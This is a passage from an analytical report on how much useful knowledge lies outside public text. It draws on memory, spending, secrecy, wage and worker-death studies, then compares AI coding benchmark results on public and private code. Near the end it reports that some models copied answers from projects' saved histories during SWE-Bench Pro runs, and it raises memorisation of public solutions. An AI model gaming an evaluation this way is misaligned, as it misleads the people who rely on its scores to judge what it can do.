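Public text may leave out more speech than writing. Lesk's figures for American telephone calls in 1994 imply about 10.5 trillion minutes of conversation. At 120 words a minute, that would be about 1,600 trillion tokens, three times the indexed web, from one country in one year. His figures also imply that Americans averaged nearly two hours a day on the telephone, which looks too high. But even a tenth of the total would be 160 trillion tokens a year, and hardly anyone transcribed the calls. Collins and Thorne say that physicists form their judgements in conversations, and these are also mostly spoken.

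All these counts measure volume, which has little to do with usefulness. Five years of monthly prices from sixty suppliers would probably take up less space than the messages that passed through Meta's apps in one second of 2020, yet the prices could save an oven maker a good deal of money and most of the messages would be of no use to it. Volume is an even worse guide when the counts include pictures and video. Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?* reports an estimate by Hilbert and López that people had stored 2 × 10²¹ bits by 2007. That is more than 100,000 times the raw text of the indexed web, but it does not follow that text holds less than a thousandth of one per cent of human knowledge.

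### Counting what people remember

Much knowledge isn't recorded anywhere, so another approach is to estimate how much people remember. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how Landauer estimated the amount people remember. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then answered questions about them minutes or days later. The questions were often multiple choice, to detect even vague memories. To allow for lucky or intelligent guesses, researchers often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent learning. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material, which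 adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits over a lifetime. He also used other methods, such as estimating how much adults must know to do what they do. Lesk lists five of Landauer's results, which range from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits.

Lesk multiplied Landauer's figure by the six billion people then alive to compare human memory with sales of computer storage. The same can be done for today's population of about 8.2 billion and the indexed web:

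| | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human memory | 8.2 billion people × 10⁹ bits | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

By this estimate, people remember about 500 times as much as the public web contains. Landauer's lowest and highest results would put the ratio at 250 and 1,700. The ratio would also be higher if the text were measured as strictly as the memories. Landauer tried to exclude what people could have guessed, but raw text contains many letters and words that a reader could predict. Good software can compress it to about an eighth of its size, and using the compressed size would raise the ratio from 500 to about 4,000.

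The ratio, however large, is a poor guide to missing knowledge because it counts the same knowledge again for every person who has it. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, nearly all of it the meanings of words. Counted separately for a billion speakers, this comes to 1.25 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about three-quarters of the raw size of the indexed web. But these speakers largely share the same knowledge, and language models have learned English from public text.

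Suppose instead that a share *s* of each person's memory is known to nobody else and written down nowhere. The total is then

8 × 10¹⁸ × *s* bits

This equals the size of the indexed web when *s* is about 0.2 per cent, or some 250 kilobytes a person. Nobody has measured *s*, but 0.2 per cent seems small, so the unwritten total may well be larger than the written one, even after allowing for overlap between people.

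The more serious objection is that most of what only one person remembers has no economic use. A purchasing manager remembers the layout of her grandmother's kitchen and the weather on her wedding day. These memories probably take up far more of her 10⁹ bits than her sense of which suppliers will deliver late, and the estimate counts every bit equally, though an employer would pay only for what she knows about suppliers.

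Landauer's method also misses much of what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. Merkle notes that it did not measure how much a person learns in order to ride a bicycle. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Landauer's figures for pictures come to about 10 to 14 bits each. That is enough to tell a picture apart from a few thousand others, but not to describe it, let alone record what a skilled person sees in it. Estimates based on the number of connections between brain cells are at least 10,000 times as high as Landauer's, but nobody knows how much of that capacity stores anything.

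### Counting what firms spend

Measuring knowledge by spending has an advantage over measuring it in bits, because a firm that pays for knowledge presumably expects it to be worth something. *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2009) treated American businesses' spending on intangible assets as investment if it should bring benefits for more than a year. This included spending on software, research, design, brands, staff training and organisational development.

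This investment averaged about $1.2 trillion a year from 2000 to 2003. Around $425 billion of it, or 35 per cent, went on training and organisational development. That part comes closest to the procedures and habits that a company like the oven maker builds up, and outsiders seldom see the results.

Firms do not record spending on organisational development separately, so the estimate for it depends on an assumption. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel added fees for management consultants to a fifth of managers' pay, assuming that managers spend that share of their time improving how the business runs. If the true share were a tenth, the part based on managers' pay would halve.

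National statisticians have adopted only some of this approach. The American accounts treat software and research as investment, but leave out training and organisational development. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, adds data as an asset, which statisticians will mostly have to value at its production cost. That should eventually give a figure for company databases, but the figure may be far too low for a valuable database that was cheap to compile.

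Spending on intangibles is an imperfect measure of the knowledge outside public text. It includes some research that ends up in patents and journals, and spending on brands, which are valuable because the public knows about them. It also omits skills that people learn without any recorded spending, such as a manager's ability to recognise a false promise after ten years of telephone calls.

### Asking firms what they keep secret

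Surveys about innovation deal more directly with privately held knowledge. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) uses a 1994 survey of managers at 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. The managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each method of protection had been effective.

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
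| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |

Patents add to public text because applicants must publish a description of their invention. The gap between secrecy and patents is much wider for processes than for products, plausibly because a competitor can buy a new oven and take it apart but cannot easily see how the factory welds it. Public text may therefore reveal more about what firms make than about how they make it.

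Later surveys by the US National Science Foundation and the Census Bureau cover many more kinds of business. They also found that firms that do research rate trade secrets as important more often than patents.

The 51 per cent is an average of managers' estimates of how often secrecy worked. It is not the share of innovations that remain secret, because a firm can patent one part of an invention and conceal another. The survey also gives minor improvements the same weight as breakthroughs. It leaves out ordinary business information, such as supplier prices and customer complaints, and it cannot detect knowledge that the laboratories had never put into words.

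### What employers pay for experience

Wages may reflect tacit knowledge that the other measures miss. If someone who has done a job for ten years earns more than an equally educated beginner, the employer may be paying for things the beginner could not have learned from books. The wage increase from staying with one employer might show the value of knowing that firm's own customs, files and people.

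Economists have had trouble measuring how much time with one employer raises a worker's pay, because workers who find a good job tend to stay in it, so high pay may cause long service rather than result from it. Topel (1991), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, estimated that ten years with one employer raised a typical American man's wage by over 25 per cent. Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, re-examined the evidence and put the figure at about 11 per cent.

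Much of even this smaller amount may reflect knowledge of an occupation. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in the same occupation went with wages 12 to 20 per cent higher and that, after accounting for this, time with a particular employer made little difference. If so, most of the knowledge that earns an experienced purchasing manager higher pay would be just as useful at another firm. Some of it might be in textbooks and online forums, where a model could have learned it.

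But wages can understate the value of firm-specific knowledge. No other company would pay the manager for knowing who at the oven maker can approve an urgent order, so her employer has little need to pay her for it, even if it is worth a great deal to the company. Wages can also overstate that value, since some firms raise pay with seniority simply to discourage people from leaving.

Differences between countries are another reason for caution. *Life Cycle Wage Growth across Countries* (Lagakos, Moll and colleagues, 2018) found that wages rise about twice as steeply with experience in rich countries as in poor ones. People in rich countries may learn more at work, but they may also find it easier to move to jobs that pay for what they already know.

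### Why no measure gives a share

These measures give a very wide range of estimates. Private text exceeds the indexed web by about five to one on the lowest estimate and by nearly twenty to one if a decade of email is included, while the crude comparison with human memory gives hundreds or thousands to one. The wage estimates suggest a much smaller amount, since ten years at one firm adds perhaps a tenth or a quarter to a worker's pay. These results are all compatible with a large amount of useful knowledge outside public text, but they do not support a figure of 80 or 90 per cent, or any other share, because bits, dollars, innovations and wages measure different things.

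A common unit would not solve the problem, because the value of a piece of knowledge depends on what one already knows. In the late-delivery example, the manager's case alone reduced the expected error from 3 to 8/3. The chatbot's two cases alone reduced it from 3 to 2, and adding the manager's case then reduced it to 0.

If the manager's case comes first, it removes 1/3 out of a possible 3, so her private knowledge accounts for 11 per cent of the improvement. If it comes after the chatbot's cases, it removes 2 out of 3, or 67 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a developer whose model has already learned from the public web is in the second situation. For that developer, a small private record can be worth far more than its size suggests, or nothing if the public data already implies its contents.

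## What happens to output when knowledge is lost, moved or written down?

Wages and file sizes are only indirect evidence of what knowledge is worth. Researchers get more direct evidence by comparing output before and after a firm suddenly lost knowledge, newcomers tried to acquire it, or somebody published it. Unexpected deaths of experts come close to a true experiment, which nobody has run because it would mean removing experts from firms at random.

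### Worker deaths in small German firms

When an employee resigns, the cause may be trouble at the firm, so a fall in output afterwards proves little about what the employee knew. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoid this problem by studying about 34,000 full-time German workers under 65 who died unexpectedly. Their firms had between 3 and 30 full-time staff. The study leaves out anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. It matches each worker who died with one of the same age, sex and education, and similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody died that year. Pay followed the same path in both groups of firms before the deaths, so a later difference probably resulted from the death.

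When a worker died, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 per cent in the following year, and they became more likely to stay at the firm. If the firm could have immediately hired an equally good replacement, the death would not have changed what it paid everyone else. Over five years, the remaining workers' combined extra pay came to about €4,241, or 13 per cent of the average deceased worker's annual earnings. Most of it went to colleagues in the same occupation as the worker who died, because the employer now needed them more. When a manager or specialist died, the earnings of colleagues in other occupations fell, presumably because their work had depended partly on that person's.

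Jäger and colleagues use these changes in pay and a model of how firms hire to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of the worker's annual salary, or about €21,000 to €88,000 for the average person in the study. Surveys of what firms spend on recruiting and training usually find a cost of about one month's pay, which would be less than €3,000. The new estimate is higher partly because it also includes the cost of keeping the remaining staff and of losing someone whose skills suited the firm.

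Only some of this cost reflects lost knowledge, because a firm also has to advertise the job, interview candidates and manage while the post is empty. The effects were larger where the local labour market had few people in the deceased worker's occupation. This suggests that scarce occupational skills matter as well as knowledge of one firm's customs, which agrees with Kambourov and Manovskii's evidence on wages. The study had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, but Jäger and colleagues cite earlier work by Isen, who found that revenue fell by more than labour costs after a worker's death, so the firms had been getting more from these workers than they paid them.

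The missing knowledge may have been tacit, like the purchasing manager's ability to recognize a false promise, or local, like the news of forty spare motors. It may even have been codified and privately held, if only the deceased worker knew which file it was in. The German records don't show which kind it was. A loss after a death shows that nobody else at the firm had the knowledge at the time, but the worker could perhaps have explained it to a colleague in an afternoon.

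### The deaths of star scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent, and the decline was lasting. Scientists publish much of what they know, and these scientists' publications were still available, so their collaborators had lost something that the publications did not supply.

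Azoulay and colleagues found that the effect of losing a star depended mainly on how similar a collaborator's research was to the star's, and less on their physical or social closeness. This suggests that the stars had been supplying ideas, more than introductions or help with winning grants.

The star may not yet have had some of those ideas. If a colleague used to suggest a promising question every spring, her collaborators lose a new question each year after she is gone, even if they have notes of all her past suggestions. This would explain a lasting decline at least as well as the loss of a fixed stock of know-how, which the collaborators might have rebuilt in time. The study is therefore mainly evidence about tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The decline may also reflect the loss of unpublished results, and the study cannot separate either effect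 from the loss of the star's own labour.

The death of a leading scientist can hurt collaborators without hurting science as a whole. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died at the peak of their abilities. After the deaths, researchers from other fields moved in, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person was alive.

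### Building a laser from published accounts

Studies of deaths cannot show what it would have taken to pass the knowledge on. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) examined scientists who were trying to acquire a skill that others already had. It followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser called a TEA laser.

It is difficult to pass an even electrical discharge through this laser's gas at atmospheric pressure, because the current tends to jump across in a single arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first managed it in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

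Collins interviewed the British scientists in 1971 and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had originated. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. People could not pass on the skill at second hand either. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

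Some of the failures occurred because scientists withheld knowledge they could have put into words. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove that its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. The Canadians gave engineers' drawings to the firms that bought their patent rights, so at least part of the knowledge was codified and privately held.

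In other cases, the scientists did not know what mattered. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant, and a visitor noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another British group built what appeared to be an exact copy of a working laser. It failed, and they gave up because they could not explain why. One scientist said he had four contradictory theories of how the devices worked.

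The missing knowledge could be as simple as the fact that a laser's electrodes did not need an exact shape. One laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curve and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to machine electrodes to that precision and could not. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

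Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins considered the case unusually suitable for his argument because the field was new and the scientists had learned few of the necessary skills during their training. He also did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. A later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

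Collins found a similar problem in measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Russian scientists made these measurements about 20 years before others could repeat them. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, suggests that adding a little information to experimental reports could help others reproduce findings. If so, some of what the written record lacks is easy to obtain, and authors leave it out from habit.

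### Where a car plant's improvements were kept

The laser builders learned from people who had already done the work. If factories worked the same way, most of what a plant gained from experience would stay with its experienced workers. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) examined this in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, using detailed production records from a car assembly plant. The plant had just introduced a redesigned car, new machines and a system in which teams shared responsibility for tasks.

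Defects per car fell by more than 80 per cent in the first eight weeks. According to NBER's *Learning by Doing* (2012), a summary of the study, each tenfold increase in the number of cars built so far halved the defect rate. If *N* is that number and *A* is a constant, the defect rate *D* is approximately

*D* = *A* *N*^(−0.30)

Each doubling of *N* therefore reduced defects by about 19 per cent.

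A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had only watched the first shift for a week, and they probably had less experience on average, because senior workers mostly chose the first shift. Yet the second shift started with a much lower defect rate than the first shift had at the time, and it kept making fewer errors for the rest of the production year. If the improvement had consisted of skills held by the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with many defects and gone through the same learning.

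Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge, although much of it had passed through them. Two other findings support this conclusion. Defects rose only slightly when workers were absent, and the same stations on the line had problems on both shifts, although different people worked at them.

Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, has published an account of the study that explains how this happened. Each team was responsible for five consecutive operations and wrote any problems on a whiteboard. Managers visited about every two weeks and decided with the team what to change, such as the layout of tools or the order of operations. If a worker discovered that a badly placed tool caused mistakes, the team could move it, and the next worker could then avoid those mistakes without knowing that anyone had made them.

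The knowledge in this case was at first local or tacit and concerned particular tasks. Workers wrote some of it on the whiteboards, and then the plant's layout and procedures meant that each new worker no longer had to learn it. Little of it would have entered public data at any stage.

This evidence concerns defects at one plant, which had an unusually direct way of collecting what workers noticed. It does not show that someone with no experience of factory work could have done as well. The improvements were also specific to each version of the car. When the plant introduced a second and a third version, defects on each started high again, even though all three shared the same basic structure.

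### Rising labour hours at Lockheed

Workers seem to have kept more of the knowledge at Lockheed, the American aircraft maker. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, analysed the labour hours that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Studies of aircraft production usually describe learning with the formula

*L* = *A* *E*^*θ*

Here *L* is the labour needed for one aircraft, *E* is the number built so far, *A* is a constant, and *θ* is a negative number that describes how fast labour falls with experience. The traditional estimate is that labour falls by 20 per cent each time *E* doubles, so *θ* is about −0.32.

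Lockheed did slightly better than this at first. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first, a fall of about 23 per cent per doubling. At that rate, the 224th would have taken about 174,000 hours. But the hours started to rise after the 112th aircraft and peaked at the 181st, which Lockheed completed in 1980.

Benkard's main explanation is organisational forgetting, in which a firm's production experience loses value over time. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. Aircraft makers laid workers off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. Under the union contract, senior workers could also move into vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could affect as many as ten positions, and many of those who moved needed retraining.

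Other explanations fit less well. If hours per aircraft had risen because Lockheed kept idle workers on during a slump, they should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. A strike in late 1977 came when production was already slow. A new version with a shorter fuselage does account for some of the rise, because experience with the older versions was only partly useful for building it. Benkard's data cannot show whether individual workers forgot or those who remembered left. Both are plausible, since a single assembly could take up to four weeks and a worker might go a long time without repeating a task.

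Benkard distinguishes industries in which engineers keep adjusting the process, such as chemicals, from labour-intensive ones in which workers improve mainly by repetition. The car plant employed many workers, but its improvements mostly resembled those in the chemical industry. This may be because it built nearly 200,000 cars a year, so correcting one operation could benefit almost that many cars in that year. At Lockheed, a correction would have benefited at most 42 aircraft a year, so it may often have been cheaper to rely on a mechanic's skill than to redesign the task. Neither study tests this explanation.

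### Technical books in Meiji Japan

In 1870, most people in the world could not read the technical literature of the Industrial Revolution. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that 84 per cent of the books from that time were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and very few were in Japanese.

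Translators could not easily solve this problem, because Japanese lacked words for much of the new technology. Japan's Meiji government (1868–1912) produced technical dictionaries and paid for translations on a large scale. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese. Manufacturing's share of Japanese exports tripled between 1883 and 1896.

Japan changed in many other ways in this period, so the timing alone proves little. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared industries that could learn a great deal from British technology, such as textiles, with others that could learn little, such as charcoal. They measured this by how closely the vocabulary of each industry's English-language manuals resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers of times that word *i* appears in two texts, a standard measure of their similarity is

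Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Suppose the patents contain "spindle" three times and "boiler" four times, a cotton manual contains "spindle" four times and "boiler" three times, and neither text contains any other words. The similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A charcoal manual that used neither word would score 0.

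Industries with higher scores grew faster in Japan. If one industry's score was a standard deviation above another's, a typical gap between industries, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. Over thirty years, the difference in productivity would add up to roughly 40 per cent.

This pattern appeared in Japan only after the burst of translation. Until 1890, industries that relied heavily on British technology had been losing ground there, as in much of Asia. On average, the pattern never appeared in other regions without a large technical literature, and it was weaker in regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian. The scores depend only on English manuals and British patents, so they cannot simply reflect Japanese publishers' decisions to translate books for industries that were already growing.

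But something else that arrived around 1890 and helped the same industries could have produced the same result. Japan also hired foreign engineers and imported machines, and the industries with the most to learn from Britain presumably used them most. The books may have been useful mainly to people who also had those engineers and machines. Juhász and colleagues suggest that access to technical knowledge was "necessary (although not sufficient)" for industrialisation.

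The study measures what happened when more people could read books that already existed in other languages, so it is about codified knowledge. It does not test how much of a British spinner's skill could be put into a book, though somebody had already written a good deal of it down. An 1851 manual for American cotton spinners covered everything from the dimensions of the mill to the operation and maintenance of each machine.

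### Why the results differ

| Study | Kind of knowledge | Where the evidence suggests it was |
|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues | Tacit, local or privately held | Partly with the worker who died |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Mainly tacit | With the star scientist |
| Collins | Tacit and privately held | In laboratories with a working laser |
| Levitt and colleagues | Local and tacit, later partly codified | In the plant's layout and procedures |
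| Benkard | Mainly tacit | Largely with the workforce |
| Juhász and colleagues | Codified | In books, once people could read them |

Written accounts were not enough for the laser builders but seem to have helped Japanese manufacturers. One reason may be that the people who wrote the early laser articles were mostly trying to establish that they had been first, while the author of a spinning manual was trying to teach people to run a mill. Manufacturers had also used spinning machines for about a century by the 1880s and knew which details mattered, whereas the physicists of 1971 were still finding that out.

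The studies also measure success differently. Collins asked whether each laboratory could make one device work, while Juhász and colleagues looked at whole industries, which can grow quickly even if many firms read the manuals and fail. The industry results therefore don't rule out a large remaining role for tacit knowledge.

The car plant and Japan cases suggest that much know-how can be stored outside the minds of the people who first had it. This weakens the claim that tacit knowledge sets a permanent limit on AI, but the know-how may still not end up in data that a language model can learn from. A model trained on everything ever published about cars would still lack information about where that plant's workers had moved their tools, and why.

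Someone also needs a reason to record the knowledge. The car plant made its managers responsible for acting on what workers wrote on the whiteboards, and the government employed 74 per cent of the translators in Japan. The laser scientists, however, were competing with one another. One from a small laboratory told Collins that he would have loved to tell everyone everything, but feared that larger laboratories would take his ideas and get ahead of him.

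## Do AI systems perform worse where the knowledge is not public?

Scientists who tried to build a laser from published articles failed without help from someone who had already built one. A language model would not necessarily fail where they did, since it learns differently and from far more text. AI systems score lower on unpublished material in several tests, but unpublished tasks also tend to differ from published ones in other ways. They may be harder or longer, or the testers may have given the system less time.

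### What a clean test would need

Suppose a software company has written 400 small programs for its own use. It tosses a coin for each program, publishes the program if the coin lands heads, and waits until AI developers have trained new models on the published ones. It then asks one of those models to make a new change to every program, with the same tools, permissions and time limit. Because chance decided which programs became public, the two groups should be about equally difficult, and a clear difference in scores would be due to publication.

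Even the changes to the published programs have to be new. Otherwise the model might have seen the solution in training and could score well by remembering it. An employer cares more about whether training on the published code helps the model make a change nobody has made yet.

If the model did worse on the unpublished programs, the company could repeat those tasks with its programmers' private notes in the model's context:

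value of the notes = score with the notes − score without them

If the notes closed the gap, any company willing to share its files with the model could solve the problem. If the notes made no difference, they may have left out what the programmers know tacitly, or the model may have been unable to use them.

Existing studies each cover only part of this design.

### Public and private code

Software offers the nearest thing to a direct comparison. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe a benchmark, or standard test, of 1,865 programming tasks. They built it at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI systems. The tasks come from 41 software projects in three sets:

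| Set | Tasks | Projects | Where the code comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open-source projects, with the tasks kept secret |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Start-ups that sold Scale access to their private code |

Each task is based on a past change in which a project's programmers fixed a bug or added a feature. The model receives the code from before the change, with a description of what to do, and edits the files. Software then checks that the edited code passes both the tests that the old code failed and the ones it already passed. The programmers' own solutions averaged 107 lines across about four files.

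The model can read all of the project's code in both the public and the commercial set. When it works on a start-up's program, it lacks only prior training on that program and whatever the start-up's programmers knew but did not write into the code. Scale's staff supplied some of that unwritten knowledge by rewriting vague descriptions and listing detailed requirements, sometimes including the exact names that the tests required. A programmer would often have to ask a colleague for such details. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform without access to a company's files.

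It is also uncertain whether the models had trained on the public projects. Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. They expected this to deter AI companies from training on the code. If it did, the code in both sets was new to the models, and a performance gap between the sets needs another explanation.

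Some early scores may exaggerate the gap. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7 per cent of the public tasks and 9.1 per cent of the commercial ones, but the two runs may have had different limits. Scale AI ran models on the public set with no cap on cost and up to 250 turns, according to its *SWE-Bench Pro* page. A turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Other runs stopped at 50 turns, and the commercial score may come from one of those.

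Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports a smaller gap between public and private code for two models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 per cent on public code and 17.8 per cent on private, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 23.1 and 14.9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 41.8 per cent in a later run on the same public tasks at its high reasoning setting. Changing how the model was run thus appears to have affected its score more than twice as much as switching from public to private code.

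Newer models allow a better comparison, because Scale ran four of them on both sets with the same harness, the program that lets a model read files and run commands. Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools, copied Scale's scores for both sets in September 2026. The last column gives the gap in percentage points. Its margin of error is √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are the margins of error of the two scores.

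| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

All four models scored lower on the commercial code, by about ten points on average, though the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance. Scale had not listed newer, stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on either leaderboard.

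The margins of error are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if every task were independent, even though the tasks come from only 11 public and 18 commercial projects. Scale Labs reports that every model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks from some projects, while some models solved more than half of the tasks from others. A few unusually difficult start-up projects could therefore produce a gap of ten points even if it made no difference whether the code was public. A different mix of programming languages might also produce such a gap, since models tended to do better in Go and Python than in JavaScript.

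Faulty tasks add to the uncertainty. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. Software engineers, five to a task, separately reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent of the 731. Some tests checked for details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

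OpenAI had recommended the benchmark only that February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because material from an older test had got into models' training data. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after the audit. Scale released a new public version with 642 validated tasks in September.

The audit did not cover the commercial tasks. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the sound tasks in both sets and none of the broken ones. If 30 per cent of the public tasks and 40 per cent of the commercial tasks were broken, it would score 56 per cent on the public set and 48 per cent on the commercial set. Faulty tests would then account for most of the average gap in the table.

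OpenAI's figures also suggest that some models may have known the public answers. The agents' audit found that lax tests were the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the public tasks. About another 23 per cent had faults that mostly make a correct solution more likely to fail, such as a misleading description. A model that failed all of that 23 per cent could score at most 77 per cent, but OpenAI reports that the best models had reached 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed some of those tasks. They may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, as good programmers also do, or learned the original solutions in training.

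Some models found the solutions during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' saved histories. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 tasks when run with the harness that produced the table's scores. The harness's developers dealt with the problem in March 2026, but Scale has not said which version it used. Copying may have raised scores on both sets, so its effect on the gap is unclear.

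Scale has kept scores on the held-out set private, but they could help to separate these explanations. The held-out and public sets both contain open-source code, so if models did worse on the held-out set, the likely reason would be that they had memorised the public solutions or that developers had tuned them to the public tasks. A further drop on the commercial set would be harder to explain in this way.

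The change over time is more informative than the gap. The best score on the commercial set rose from 17.8 per cent in September 2025 to 51.5 per cent a year later. The harness also changed, so better models don't account for the whole rise. But the models still became much better at working with the start-ups' code, even though it remained private. Much of what held the earlier models back must therefore have been something other than a lack of training on that code.

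### What open code leaves out

The code in an open-source project is public, but its developers may know much about it that they have never written down. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools helped such developers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

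The trial had 16 developers and 246 real tasks. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

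*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (*S* = 0.19), after adjustment for how difficult they had expected each task to be. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the result and found evidence for five. One was "implicit repository context", meaning that the AI did not use the developers' tacit knowledge of the project. The other four were the developers' excessive faith in AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and the unreliability of the AI's work.

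The evidence for missing tacit knowledge is weaker than the evidence for some of the other causes, because it consists of what developers told the researchers. The evidence on reliability includes counts and recordings. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its work. An AI system may write poor code because it was never told the project's unwritten customs, but it may also make mistakes that any competent programmer new to the project would avoid. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to measure the causes separately.

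AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. This could be because they had valuable knowledge that the AI lacked, but the same pattern can arise without any difference in what the AI knows. Suppose the AI performs equally well for everyone, so that a change takes 40 minutes with AI, whoever makes it. An expert who could have made it alone in 30 minutes takes a third longer with AI, so *S* = 0.33. A newcomer who would have needed three hours saves more than two, so *S* = −0.78.

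Some of the AI's failures concerned requirements that projects do write down. In early tests on several of the same projects, agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the main part of a change without human help, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. One project in the trial had long contribution guidelines that a newcomer or an agent could have read.

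The trial used tools from early 2025, and later results look different. METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. For those ten, AI cut the time by an estimated 18 per cent, though the true figure could lie between a 38 per cent cut and a 9 per cent increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4 per cent cut, with a range from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase.

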